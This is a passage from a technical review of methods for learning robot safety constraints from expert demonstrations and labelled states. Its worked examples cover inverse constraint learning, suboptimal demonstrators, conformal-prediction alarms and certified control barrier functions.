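This result requires the unconstrained policy to visit every state and the expert to visit every state outside the tube. Qadri and colleagues ensure this by assuming that both act partly at random, with a bonus for variety. The method in effect forbids every state the expert never visits, which is the strict answer again, but the assumption ensures that she visits every safe state. Any safe states she missed would also get infinite scores. They acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee, and suggest pooling demonstrations of many tasks.

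By contrast, the test of Chou and colleagues can never prove the state at 30 metres and 20 metres per second unsafe, because the true failure set always fits the data and does not contain that state. Without an assumed shape for the failure set, the test can never prove the state safe either, because no demonstration passes through it. The state therefore stays undecided however many demonstrations there are.

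To test their claim, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to drive round a circular obstacle of radius 1. The state was the car's position and heading. Both cars had a basic forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance such as wind could push them at up to 0.6 in each of two directions. One car, the more agile, could change its speed by up to 1.5 either way and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. The other car's limits were both 0.7.

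The tubes differ because only the agile car can reverse faster than the disturbance can push it forward. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, while the less agile car can reverse at only 0.1. If the less agile car gets too close while facing the obstacle, the disturbance can push it in before it has time to turn away.

For each car, the experimenters trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' method on these demonstrations and separately computed the true tube on a grid of 8 million states. Both the tube and the learned unsafe set were larger for the less agile car. In plots, the learned sets resemble the tubes. The paper attributes the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited.

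The quantitative evidence is weaker. The paper charts accuracy, precision and recall over three training runs, but according to the caption, these are comparisons with the failure set. The evidence for a match with the tube is therefore mainly that the plots look similar, for one obstacle and one kind of car. The first proof does not depend on this experiment, and the braking car is a simple case of the proof's result.

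Earlier studies often used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this led people to assume that the methods recover the failure set.

### Taking the constraint to another car

For the same car, learning the tube can be an advantage. A planner given only the wall's position must compute whether the car can still stop, whereas a planner given the tube can check whether the car's current distance and speed fall inside it. The states outside the tube are also the largest set that a control barrier function could keep the car inside.

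The tube depends on the brakes, however, so it changes when the car does. The table shows how far from the wall each car must be to avoid a crash:

| Speed (m/s) | Original car, braking at 5 m/s² | Better brakes, 8 m/s² | Worse brakes, 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 m | 6 m | 20 m |
| 20 | 40 m | 25 m | 80 m |
| 30 | 90 m | 56 m | 180 m |

Suppose we apply the constraint learned from the original car to the car with better brakes. At 20 metres per second, the second car has to stay at least 40 metres from the wall, although it could stop in 25. If a task requires it to pass a point 30 metres from the wall at that speed, the constraint forbids the task even though the car could do it safely. Further demonstrations in the original car would not remove these false-unsafe errors.

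With worse brakes, the result depends on how the car uses the constraint. If it checks only its present state and starts braking at 40 metres, it will hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. A planner that simulates the new car far enough ahead can avoid this. It would find that braking any later than 80 metres leads into the forbidden states, and would start braking there.

Such a planner can use the original car's tube instead of the wall without ruling out any safe run. When the weaker car brakes in time, its distance from the wall is always at least twice what the original car would need, so it never enters the original tube. Qadri and colleagues assume that a less agile system has a larger tube. A safe run of that system stays outside its own tube, and so outside the smaller one too. It therefore does not follow that moving a constraint from a moderately agile system to a less agile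 one makes the robot too cautious, as they argue. Their argument holds for moves to a more agile system, such as the car with better brakes. They did not test any of these transfers experimentally.

The paper suggests two ways to recover the failure set itself. One is to learn a constraint from each of several machines and forbid only the states that all of them avoid. For the cars in the table, this gives the tube of the car with the best brakes, which still forbids being within 25 metres of the wall at 20 metres per second. The forbidden set shrinks to nearly the wall alone only if one of the machines can stop almost instantly, or if their weaknesses differ enough for each to visit states that the others must avoid.

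The other suggestion is to learn from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the classifier receives only distance, not speed, demonstrations of slow parking near the wall can cover every distance above zero, leaving only the wall itself unvisited. The new car's planner must still compute that car's stopping distance.

Labels that mark only crash states remain correct for the new car, because the wall stays where it is. Labels computed by simulating what happens next have to be corrected, because they depend on the old car's braking limit, as its demonstrations do. Correcting the labels requires rerunning the simulation with the new limit, while correcting the demonstrations requires an expert to drive the new car.

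## What goes wrong when the demonstrator is not optimal or the cost function is wrong?

Suppose the floor between the door and the charger is safe everywhere, and the demonstrator takes the 10-metre detour out of habit. A learner that assumes she drives optimally will conclude that the 8-metre straight path contains an unsafe state. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption of optimality is false, so the learner adds a nonexistent obstacle to the map.

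In 2018, Chou and colleagues allowed for imperfect drivers with a suboptimality bound δ, the assumption that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times the best safe cost. A demonstration that costs c then shows only that trajectories cheaper than c/(1 + δ) are unsafe. For the detour, this means:

- With δ = 0, every path shorter than 10 metres is unsafe.
- With δ = 0.1, the limit falls to 10/1.1, or about 9.09 metres. The straight path must still contain an unsafe state, but a path of 9.5 metres may be safe.
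- With δ = 0.25, the limit is 8 metres. The straight path is not shorter than that, so the recording no longer shows that anything on it is unsafe.

The bound on the driver's suboptimality helps only if it is large enough. If the driver is 25 per cent worse than optimal and the learner allows for only 10 per cent, the learner still infers an obstacle that does not exist.

A bound that is too large creates no false obstacles, but it discards evidence, and the most precise evidence is lost first. An alternative path that pinpoints an unsafe state differs from the demonstration in only that state, and such a small change usually saves little. In the two-step drive round a corner of the stairwell, cutting the corner would have shortened the path from 20 centimetres to about 14. This saving of 29 per cent proves the shortcut unsafe even with δ = 0.1. If the same corner is part of a 10-metre recording,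 the shortcut saves only 0.6 per cent, and a bound of 1 per cent removes the proof. We therefore learn more from an imperfect driver on short drives close to the hazard, as long as the bound also holds for those drives.

### A test with human drivers

Chou and colleagues also tried a softer rule, which gives each trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration a probability of being unsafe. They tested it on demonstrations from people who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. The car moved at a fixed speed, and the cost was travel time. For a demonstration with cost c, they treated every trajectory with a cost below 0.9c as certainly unsafe, and the probability fell linearly from 1 at 0.9c to 0 at c. If the demonstration has a cost of 10, a trajectory with a cost of 9.5 is unsafe with probability 0.5, and one with a cost of 9.9 is unsafe with probability 0.1.

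Each cell of the map then gets an estimated probability of being unsafe. Along a lower-cost trajectory, these probabilities must add up to at least the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. If the trajectory with cost 9.5 has one undecided cell, that cell gets at least 0.5, but if it has five, each might get only 0.1.

The map from this test had the highest error of all the experiments in the paper. Chou and colleagues expected this, because the rule will sometimes misjudge whether a trajectory is safe. The figure of 0.9 was an assumption about the drivers, equivalent to a δ of about 0.11. The cells that the method marked as guaranteed unsafe did lie within the true unsafe set plus a margin. But the theoretical margin was roughly the distance the car could cover in 19.1 seconds, the duration of the longest trajectory, so the guarantee gives little information about where the box is.

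Human demonstrations caused the same problem in the 2020 test with the drink-serving arm. Chou and colleagues report that the older sampling method's accuracy dipped because some trajectories that cost less than the human demonstrations were safe.

### A dislike that the learner does not know about

A perfect optimiser can mislead the learner too. Suppose the straight path crosses a ramp, and the driver dislikes the climb as much as 4 extra metres of driving. For her the straight path costs 8 + 4 = 12 and the detour costs 10, so she takes the detour. A learner who counts only length will again wrongly infer an obstacle on the straight path. A suboptimality bound of 10 per cent does not prevent this error, because the detour is 25 per cent longer than the straight path.

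Further recordings make this mistake worse, because drivers who all dislike the climb will all avoid the ramp. Careless drivers err in different ways, so one of them may eventually drive straight across and show that the floor is safe. In the probabilistic model with β = 1, if the learner counts only length, three detours make a prohibition about 590 times as likely as no prohibition. If the learner uses the true cost, the same three detours make a prohibition only about 1.5 times as likely, because a driver with no constraint would usually take the detour anyway.

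The false obstacle remains until climbing the ramp is worthwhile. If the route over the ramp costs 12 and the only other route to some goal costs 13, the demonstrator will drive over the ramp, and the recording will show that it is safe.

Chou and colleagues assumed a known cost in 2018 because, they argue, it is otherwise unclear whether a demonstrator moved as she did to avoid a penalty or to improve her true cost. Errors in a learned dynamics model can mislead in the same way, by making an impossible shortcut look like one she rejected.

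### Giving the program some slack

One way to make an integer program tolerate errors is to penalise violations of some conditions instead of forbidding them. In the grid example, the condition for the straight path was O(1) + … + O(7) ≥ 1. Adding a slack variable s ≥ 0 changes it to O(1) + … + O(7) ≥ 1 − s, and the program minimises the total slack.

Suppose one driver takes the detour out of habit and another drives straight across all seven squares. The second recording sets all seven variables to 0, so the original program has no solution. The new program resolves this contradiction by setting s = 1. But if nobody drives straight across, the recordings don't contradict each other, and the program can keep the false obstacle without using any slack.

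The relaxed KKT method of 2020 similarly minimises violations of the optimality conditions but still requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. Suppose the robot must pass at least θ metres to one side of the straight line, and the true value of θ is 2.5. A driver who turns at 3 metres satisfies all the conditions with θ = 3, so the method finds no violation and forbids half a metre of safe floor.

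If a second driver turns at 2.8 metres, θ cannot exceed 2.8. The program sets θ to 2.8, which gives a violation of 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 for the first driver. The driver who passes closest to the hazard therefore sets the boundary. Adding better drivers moves it towards the true value, but adding drivers who stay farther away does not change it.

### Learning the cost and the constraint together

If the cost function is uncertain, the KKT method can treat the function's weights as additional unknowns. Suppose the ground rises towards the straight line, so that each metre the turning point moves outwards saves the driver an unknown amount w in climbing. When the turning point is 3 metres out, the path length grows by 1.2 metres for each metre it moves further. Stationarity then requires 1.2 − w − λ = 0, where λ is the hidden constraint's multiplier and cannot be negative.

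In one kind of solution, w is below 1.2, λ is positive and the boundary must be at 3 metres. In the other, w is exactly 1.2, λ is zero, and the dislike of climbing explains the whole detour without a constraint. A learner who allows any w from 0 to 2 therefore cannot prove that anything is unsafe, but one who knows only that w is at most 1 can still place the boundary at exactly 3 metres.

Uncertainty about the cost function is therefore a problem only if one of the possible cost functions could explain the behaviour without the constraint. Chou and colleagues demonstrated this with a box-shaped obstacle and two families of cost functions. The first family had only two weights, each between −5 and 5, and the method could not prove any state safe or unsafe. With negative weights, the demonstrator prefers the longest possible path, so the recorded detours would be locally optimal even without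 an obstacle. The second family had 20 weights, each between 0.001 and 5, so every cost function penalised movement. With this family, the method recovered the whole safe set and the whole unsafe set.

Joint inference was also tested on a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid buildings and keep a fragile load steady. The constraints had 23 unknown parameters. A solver produced six demonstrations using a cost with six weights, all equal to 1, but the learner was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each weight. Although the sampling method had the exact cost, joint inference did about as well on the simpler constraints and better on the unsafe sets.

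The learner still needed a correct list of what the demonstrator might care about. If the list contains length but not climbing, no choice of weights can represent the driver who dislikes the ramp.

### Learning without the demonstrators' goals

It is also possible to use only the fact that the demonstrators behaved safely. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, do this with a method called CoCoRL, for Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning. It works with soft constraints, which limit an expected total, and has three steps:

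1. Summarise each demonstrator's policy by its expected totals of certain features, such as seconds spent driving fast and seconds spent on wet floor.
2. Form the convex hull of these summaries, which consists of all their weighted averages.
3. For a new task, find the policy with the highest reward whose summary lies in the hull.

Suppose one driver averages 6 seconds of fast driving and 1 second on wet floor, and another averages 2 and 5. A policy that averages 4 and 3 is halfway between them. If each constraint limits a weighted sum of these two features, the policy's sum is the average of the drivers' sums. Neither driver exceeds the limit, so the policy can't either, whatever the weights and the limit are.

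This proof holds whatever the drivers wanted and however well they pursued it, so the habitual detour and the dislike of climbing do not invalidate it. It does require the constraint to be a weighted sum of the listed features. If the only feature were the average distance from the stairwell, a robot could match the drivers' average and still fall in.

The hull is also the largest set that the evidence supports. Lindner and colleagues show that, for any policy outside it, there is a possible constraint that forbids the policy, along with possible goals for which every demonstrator was optimal. The learner can permit more policies only by making further assumptions about the demonstrators.

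The demonstrators' skill does matter for whether the robot can do its job. If they are exactly optimal for varied goals, and rewards are weighted sums of the same features, then with enough demonstrations the hull contains an optimal policy for new tasks of the same kind. For a true safe set with ten corners, about 1,060 demonstrations guarantee this with 95 per cent confidence. If the demonstrators are only probably near-optimal, the guarantee can require billions of demonstrations even with two features, because its formula covers the worst case.

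The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In one, a simulated car learned to cross a junction, and about 200 synthetic demonstrations were enough for it to earn high rewards. In one version of this task, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the car then had to go straight on. In another version, the car learned among defensive drivers and then met aggressive ones. The policies it found were safe in every version. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car defaulted to standing still before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward.

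Lindner and colleagues compared this with inverse reinforcement learning, which explains all behaviour by rewards. The policies learned with inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these conflicted with the task. Violations became much more frequent on a new task, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

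CoCoRL's results on small grid worlds partly support the objection by Kim and colleagues that it can only replay old behaviour. When the rules of movement stayed the same, CoCoRL did exactly as well as a program that picked the best recorded policy for each new goal. This is because a reward that is a weighted sum of the features is highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. At the junction, however, CoCoRL did much better than the replay program when the car had to go straight on. Many different policies can share the same summary of a few features, so CoCoRL can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

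### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

Kim and colleagues still assume that the reward is known, but they do not require an optimal expert. Their method alternates between training the policy and training the constraint, and the expert's behaviour always satisfies the learned constraint as well as the method requires. The final policy can therefore earn at least as much reward as the expert, and they prove that it is nearly as safe as the expert under the true constraint.

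This is a weaker aim than recovering the constraint itself. Kim and colleagues tested the difference by adding random noise to the expert's actions on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The method no longer recovered the exact limit on speed or position, but the robot still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

The weaker aim becomes a problem when the constraint is applied to a new task, because with recordings of only one task the method tends to forbid every state the expert never visited.

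Kim and colleagues reduce this excess by learning one constraint from several tasks at once. The experts on every task must be safe under that constraint. A false wall in front of the window may fit the recordings of drives to the charger, but a recording of a drive to the window rules it out.

They tested this on a maze with ten goals, one in each cell of the right-hand column. The maze had 100 cells, 36 of them wall, and they compared a network trained on one task with a network trained on all ten. They also trained ten separate networks and combined them, either by averaging their outputs or by taking the highest. Their printed maps give these counts:

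| Source of the learned constraint | Open cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goal cells marked as wall (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Average of ten separate networks | 16 | 6 |
| Highest output of ten separate networks | 33 | 10 |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | 0 | 0 |

Every map marked all the true walls, so all the errors were false-unsafe. Combining the separate networks did not help because each had learned to forbid whatever its own expert did not do. Training on all the data lets one expert's path correct false walls inferred from another's. However, the maze is a favourable case because the ten tasks together covered the corridors well and the test used the same goals as the training.

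The number of tasks needed depends on the aim. To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues require as many linearly independent experts as there are state-action pairs, which means 400 experts for a floor of 100 cells with four moves in each. Every expert must be optimal, and the constraint must prevent each one from earning a higher reward.

Doing well on most new tasks requires less. With 1,000 candidate constraints, a bound in the proof implies that about 530 randomly drawn tasks are enough. With 95 per cent confidence, any candidate that permits the recorded expert behaviour on all of these tasks will also permit expert behaviour on at least 90 per cent of new tasks.

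Treating the constraint as a penalty can also fail when the learner has several tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove that for some pairs of tasks, no single penalty added to both rewards makes both experts optimal. Kim and colleagues avoid this by giving the learned constraint a different weight in each task.

### Experts who want different things

Recordings often come from people whose goals differ and whom nobody has sorted into groups. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, extend the model of Scobee and Sastry to this case. They assume a fixed number of types of expert, each with its own preferences, and a set of forbidden states that all the types share. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

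1. For each recording, estimate the probability that each type produced it.
2. Refit each type's preferences, giving more weight to the recordings that probably came from that type.
3. Add prohibitions one at a time, as in the original method, but choose each by how well it fits the recordings of all the types together.

Suppose one type of demonstrator values each grass tile at 1 and another values each rock tile at 1. A recording crosses four grass tiles and no rock. If the two types are equally common and the model's normalising constants are equal, the first type is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to have produced the recording. The algorithm can then attribute the detour over the grass to a preference, whereas a learner that assumed a single goal might wrongly infer an obstacle.

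Shah and colleagues tested this on a 6 by 6 grid, with ten simulated recordings from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rock. Water tiles were forbidden to both. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden without labels showing which expert had made each recording. It also marked several harmless tiles that neither expert had visited. Both experts travelled from the same corner to the opposite one, so their different tastes added only limited coverage. More varied starts and goals would probably remove some of these false prohibitions, as the ten goals did in the maze.

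### How a mistake can make danger look safe

If the demonstrator acts wastefully, or has a dislike that the cost function omits, the direct effect is that some safe states are wrongly labelled unsafe. This happens because the optimality assumption is used only to show that unvisited states are unsafe.

An expert who breaks the constraint causes the opposite error, because these methods assume that what she does is safe. If the true boundary is at 2.5 metres and one driver turns at 2.3, the relaxed KKT method moves its estimate of the boundary to 2.3. In CoCoRL, an unsafe demonstration expands the hull to include unsafe policies. Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations among the method's main limitations. Adding more drivers does not correct this error, because a single violation is enough to move the estimated boundary or expand the hull.

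A wrong cost function can also hide a real hazard. Suppose there is a pit on the straight path, and the learner wrongly believes that the climb adds 4 to the driver's cost. The straight path then appears to have a cost of 12, so the learner can explain the 10-metre detour without a prohibition. A cautious planner would treat the straight path as undecided, but a method that adds prohibitions only when they are needed to explain the recordings would allow it, and the robot could drive into the pit.

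An invented obstacle can have the same effect. If every lower-cost path through the pit also crosses that obstacle, forbidding the obstacle is enough to explain all the detours. A program that selects the smallest unsafe set will then not forbid the pit as well. This becomes dangerous when a new task takes the robot to the pit by another route.

Papadopoulos and Vouros criticise methods that multiply together the probabilities that each step of a trajectory is safe, then weight the product by the exponential of the reward. Such a method can reject a harmless trajectory because it is long, since 50 steps that are each 98 per cent likely to be safe give a product of only 0.36. It can also prefer a trajectory with a dangerous step if that step has a high reward, because a step with a 50 per cent chance of being safe only halves the product, while one extra unit of reward multiplies the weight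 by about 2.7.

Papadopoulos and Vouros instead assess the safety of each state separately. For a state outside the demonstrations, their algorithm penalises any estimated value higher than that of the nearest demonstrated state. This training penalty discourages the robot from seeking rewards in states that no expert visited, but does not guarantee that it avoids them.

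## What goes wrong when labels are scarce, unrepresentative or mistaken?

Training a classifier on labelled states avoids the false obstacles that come from misinterpreting an expert's behaviour, but the result depends on which states are labelled and whether the labels are correct. A robot that already drives well enters almost no unsafe states, so there are few to label.

Suppose one visited state in 1,000 is unsafe. A randomly drawn state is safe with probability 0.999, so n independent draws contain no unsafe state with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this probability must be at most 0.05:

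0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

The number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe state is about 3 divided by the rate of unsafe states, since ln(0.05) is about −3. A rate of one in a million requires about 3 million draws. The draws must be independent. A robot that records ten states per second collects 3,000 in five minutes, but each is nearly a copy of the one before, so they provide far less evidence than 3,000 states from separate runs.

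A single unsafe example does not locate a boundary, and the safer a robot already is, the more runs it takes to collect enough of them. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) used 25 crashes of a simulated quadcopter. It crashed in 52 per cent of its flights, so 25 crashes took about 48 flights. A quadcopter that crashed once in 1,000 flights would need about 25,000.

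An engineer could instead steer the robot into danger on purpose. On a public road this could kill someone, which is why Dai and colleagues rely on simulated failures. But a simulator includes only the hazards built into it, so one that models the floor as solid everywhere will never produce an unsafe label for a rotten board.

Feldman and colleagues also let the person watching stop a run when a collision looks imminent. This gives an unsafe label without a crash, but the learned boundary depends on how cautious that person is.

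### How a planner finds the errors

Even when labels are plentiful, a low average error is poor evidence that a plan is safe. Suppose a robot has to get from the door of a room to its charger. The room has 1,000 squares, in 25 rows and 40 columns. A trench fills rows 1 to 20 of one column near the middle, leaving solid floor in the last five rows. The door and the charger are both in row 1, on opposite sides of the trench and eight moves apart in a straight line. The robot can move only along rows and columns, so the shortest safe route goes up to row 21, across and back down, which takes 48 moves.

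A classifier labels 990 of 1,000 squares correctly. Nine of its ten errors are harmless squares, away from the routes in question, that it classifies as unsafe. The tenth is the trench square in row 3, which it classifies as safe. The planner then chooses a 12-move route through row 3, and the robot falls into the trench. Misclassifying any other trench square as safe would have the same result, because even a route through row 20 takes only 46 moves.

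Testing the classifier on a random square would reveal this error once in 1,000 tries. But the planner's route crosses that square on every trip from the door to the charger, because the planner compares all the permitted routes and the best one goes through it. If the ten errors were spread over the squares at random, the chance of at least one being in the trench would be about 18 per cent. Classifiers tend to make errors near boundaries, so the real chance is probably higher.

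Feldman and colleagues observed a similar problem. Their quadcopter had to cross a room with four pillars that its planner did not know about. They used 25 crashes and some safe flights to build a region of suspected unsafe states, then compared several ways of avoiding crashes, with 50 test flights each:

| Controller | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 52% |
| Planner with a heavy penalty for entering the region | 32% |
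| Planner with a lighter penalty | 30% |
| Switch to a recovery policy when a learned risk estimate is high | 50% |
| Switch to a backup controller when the plan enters the region | 14% |

The heavy penalty is almost a ban, yet the quadcopter still crashed in about a third of its flights. These crashes were concentrated at the corners of the pillars, in gaps the region did not cover. The recorded crashes came from the original planner, and a planner that avoids the places where the original crashed crashes somewhere else.

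The recovery policy did badly even though its predicted risk stayed low. Feldman and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the training data, where the risk estimate was wrong. The earlier study that introduced this policy trained it on several hundred failures and then let it practise further, so the comparison shows only how it performs with little data.

Until the first alarm, the quadcopter flies exactly as it did when the data were collected, so the alarm still applies to the kind of flight it was built for. The backup controller then steers towards the nearest recorded safe flight. This works only if a safe recording is close enough to reach and the planner looks far enough ahead to leave time for the manoeuvre.

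### Random errors, disagreements and unexplained rejections

Random labelling errors do more damage when unsafe states are rare. Suppose a person labels 100,000 states, of which 100 are unsafe, and mislabels 1 per cent of each kind. On average, she marks 99 unsafe states and 999 safe ones as unsafe, so only about 9 per cent of her unsafe labels are correct. A classifier with an infinite penalty for permitting a state labelled unsafe has to close off the floor around all 999 mislabelled safe states. She also labels one unsafe state as safe, which may open a gap like the one in the trench.

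A second person could check just the 1,098 states marked unsafe. If this person also errs 1 per cent of the time, independently of the first, keeping only the states both mark as unsafe leaves 98 unsafe states and 10 safe ones. The share of "unsafe" labels that are correct rises from 9 to 91 per cent for about 1 per cent more labelling work, but on average the check discards one more state that really is unsafe.

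Repeated labelling does not help when people mean different things by "unsafe". One person may want the robot to stay a metre from the stairwell, while another accepts 30 centimetres. In an experiment by Feldman and colleagues, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and rejected 52, for reasons such as flying too low over a table. Another person might have accepted some of those flights.

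Feldman and colleagues propose a test for such disagreements. They build a separate unsafe region from each person's labels and check whether it contains the expected share of the states that the other person flagged. If both regions pass, the labels can go into one dataset. If not, forbidding both regions respects both people's wishes but puts more of the floor off limits. Combining the labels without this test could hide a minority's concerns. If a cautious person supplied 5 per cent of the flagged states, a region that covers 95 per cent of all flagged states might leave out all of hers.

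Labels on whole trajectories cause another kind of error. They don't show which states are unsafe, so safe states in an unsafe trajectory can be wrongly labelled. Chirra and colleagues treat these wrong labels as noise, and report that their policies do nearly as well as ones trained with the true safety cost. But this noise isn't always random. If every run that ends in the stairwell first crosses a rug in front of it, and no approved run touches the rug, the data can't show that the rug is harmless. More runs of the same kind won't change that, but an approved run that crosses the rug and then turns away from the stairwell would.

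A run can be unsafe even when no single state is at fault. Low and colleagues tested their method, TraCeS, on simulated tasks in which a run is acceptable if its total safety cost is at most 25. A run with 26 small violations fails, although no one violation would be enough. TraCeS uses labels on complete runs to learn how much each time step contributed, without being given the cost function or the limit. On most of the eight main tasks, its policies stayed within the limit, and it needed far fewer labelled runs than a rival method that was also given neither.

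For a simulated walking robot, the predicted probability of approval fell sharply as the true total passed the limit, but the predictions varied more from run to run near the limit than elsewhere. This unreliability matters because a policy that gains reward by using up its safety budget will operate near the limit.

### Setting the alarm from past failures

Classifiers usually have no guaranteed limit on how many hazards they miss. *Conformal prediction* provides one by setting the alarm threshold from the ranking of past examples, without modelling how the data arise. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to driver warnings. The system gives each situation a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car.

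With 19 past situations that turned out to be unsafe, an alarm can be set to sound whenever a new situation's score is no higher than the highest of their scores. If the next unsafe situation arises in the same way as these, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The alarm misses it only if its score is the highest, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. This holds even if the score predicts danger poorly, though a poor score causes more false alarms.

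With 18 unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate the same rule could guarantee is 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent. To guarantee 5 per cent, it would have to raise an alarm every time, which would leave a learned safe set empty. Guaranteeing a miss rate of ε therefore takes at least 1/ε − 1 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 are enough for a useful alarm at 5 per cent. For a miss rate of 0.1 per cent the minimum is 999, and if one state in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting that many takes about a million states.

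Feldman and colleagues turn this into a region of the state space in four steps:

1. Record the N states at which a person stopped the robot.
2. For each one, measure the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the radius r, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
4. Sound the alarm whenever the robot comes within r of a recorded state.

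For example, nine recorded states might have nearest-neighbour distances of 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30 and 60 centimetres. A miss rate of 20 per cent requires the eighth distance, so r is 30 centimetres. A miss rate of 10 per cent requires the ninth, so r doubles to 60 centimetres around every recorded state because of one isolated point. Feldman and colleagues also subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, so that a robot close to known safe states is less likely to set off a false alarm.

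They also tried this with a quadcopter that steers by camera. A person watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. With 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones as data, the average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit for all four ways of summarising the images. The choice of summary affected only the number of false alarms.

The promised rate is an average over all the sets of examples that someone might have collected. With the 19 driving situations, the threshold in use has a 38 per cent chance (0.95¹⁹) of missing more than 5 per cent, if the examples are independent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 59 examples. A more general bound that Luo and colleagues use gives about 600, but it covers any threshold, not just the highest recorded score. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this stricter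 kind of guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence for the set actually computed.

Missed warnings can happen together even when their average rate is correct. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation between missed warnings in two sets of real driving data.

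The guarantee also depends on new failures resembling those in the data. When all of Feldman and colleagues' data came from flights that started in one half of the room, the miss rate rose steeply as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the flights in the data started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent for every mixture of test flights they tried. Having some examples of each kind of failure therefore mattered more than getting the proportions right.

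A planner that avoids the region breaks this condition completely, because all its remaining crashes happen outside the region. With the backup controller, the condition holds until the first alarm. If nearly all the backup controller's crashes came from missed alarms, its crash rate would be about 0.1 × 0.52, or 5 per cent. Feldman and colleagues report roughly this rate on average over 20 repetitions, although the rate was 14 per cent for the 50 flights in the table. They call the guarantee heuristic because it assumes that the backup controller rarely fails.

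Other work calibrates the safe set instead of an alarm. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) and *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) train a network whose output is positive at states it classifies as safe. They use conformal prediction to bound the network's error by δ and keep only the states with an output above δ. In the first paper, a state in the remaining set is unsafe with probability at most ε, at a chosen confidence level. If the network is so inaccurate that δ exceeds its highest output, no states remain.

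But this again applies to randomly drawn states. In the room with the trench, one of the 972 squares the classifier permits is unsafe. That is about 0.1 per cent, well within a limit of 1 per cent, yet the planner still drives into the trench. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) applies the same kind of calibration to barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations, and gives a bound that holds with high probability on how badly they violate the barrier conditions.

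### Proving that there are no gaps

To rule out such gaps, someone has to check every state in the safe set, including those between the samples. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, do this with data on single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Their algorithm joins the sampled states into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. It then looks for a function W that is linear on each triangle, with W ≤ 0 marking the safe set. At each corner x of triangle i, a sampled action must lead to a next state x⁺ with

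W(x⁺) − γᵢW(x) + bLcᵢ < 0.

The algorithm chooses γᵢ ≥ 0 separately for each triangle. The number b limits the slope of W, L is a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, and cᵢ is the width of the triangle. Without the last term, the condition would ensure that a corner inside the safe set leads to another state inside it. The last term accounts for the points between the corners, since moving by at most cᵢ within the triangle changes the next state by at most Lcᵢ, and the value of W at that state by at most bLcᵢ. If the condition holds at every corner, it therefore holds throughout the triangle.

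The result is a set with a deterministic guarantee that the robot can always stay inside it. The guarantee holds whatever the planner proposes, as long as the controller only takes actions that keep the robot in the set. The proof requires a value of L at least as large as the true one, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone estimates L from data and the estimate is too low.

The safety margin can be large. In one test, Strong and colleagues sampled a two-dimensional system on a square 2 units wide, with points 0.02 apart. The width of each triangle, c, is about 0.028 and L is 4.05, so the margin Lc is about 0.11. A sampled state on the boundary of the safe set must therefore lead to a state at least 0.11 inside it. Halving the spacing would halve this margin but quadruple the number of samples from 10,201.

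The method therefore finds only sets where the system can move inwards from every boundary state. It misses safe sets where the best available action at the boundary is to stay there. The search may also stop without satisfying all the conditions, leaving no valid function to return, or it may return a function that is positive everywhere, which satisfies the conditions but leaves the safe set empty.

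The published tests were more successful. For the system with 10,201 samples, the safe set was larger than one from a standard method that uses a known model. For a second system, with 441 states and 21 actions at each, the safe set was close to the largest possible. Both systems had only two dimensions. The usual way of forming the triangles becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, though newer methods reach 17. A grid with 101 points along each of six axes would also have about a trillion states. Strong and colleagues can reduce this number by sampling more densely only where the conditions are hard to satisfy.

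Their algorithm also takes the region of allowed states as given. It can prove that the robot will stay in that region, but it cannot check whether the region is correct. If a mistaken label puts the trench inside the region, the robot can fall in even though the proof is valid.

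## What have side-by-side experiments found?

Two experiments come close to testing the two approaches directly, but each compares something narrower. A direct test would have two learners infer the same hidden constraint, one from demonstrations and the other from labelled states that took the same effort to collect, and would score both on every state. In 2019, Chou and colleagues compared an integer program with a neural network, giving both the same evidence, all of it inferred from demonstrations. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared imagined violations with recorded ones, neither of which came with safety labels.

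### An integer program against a neural network

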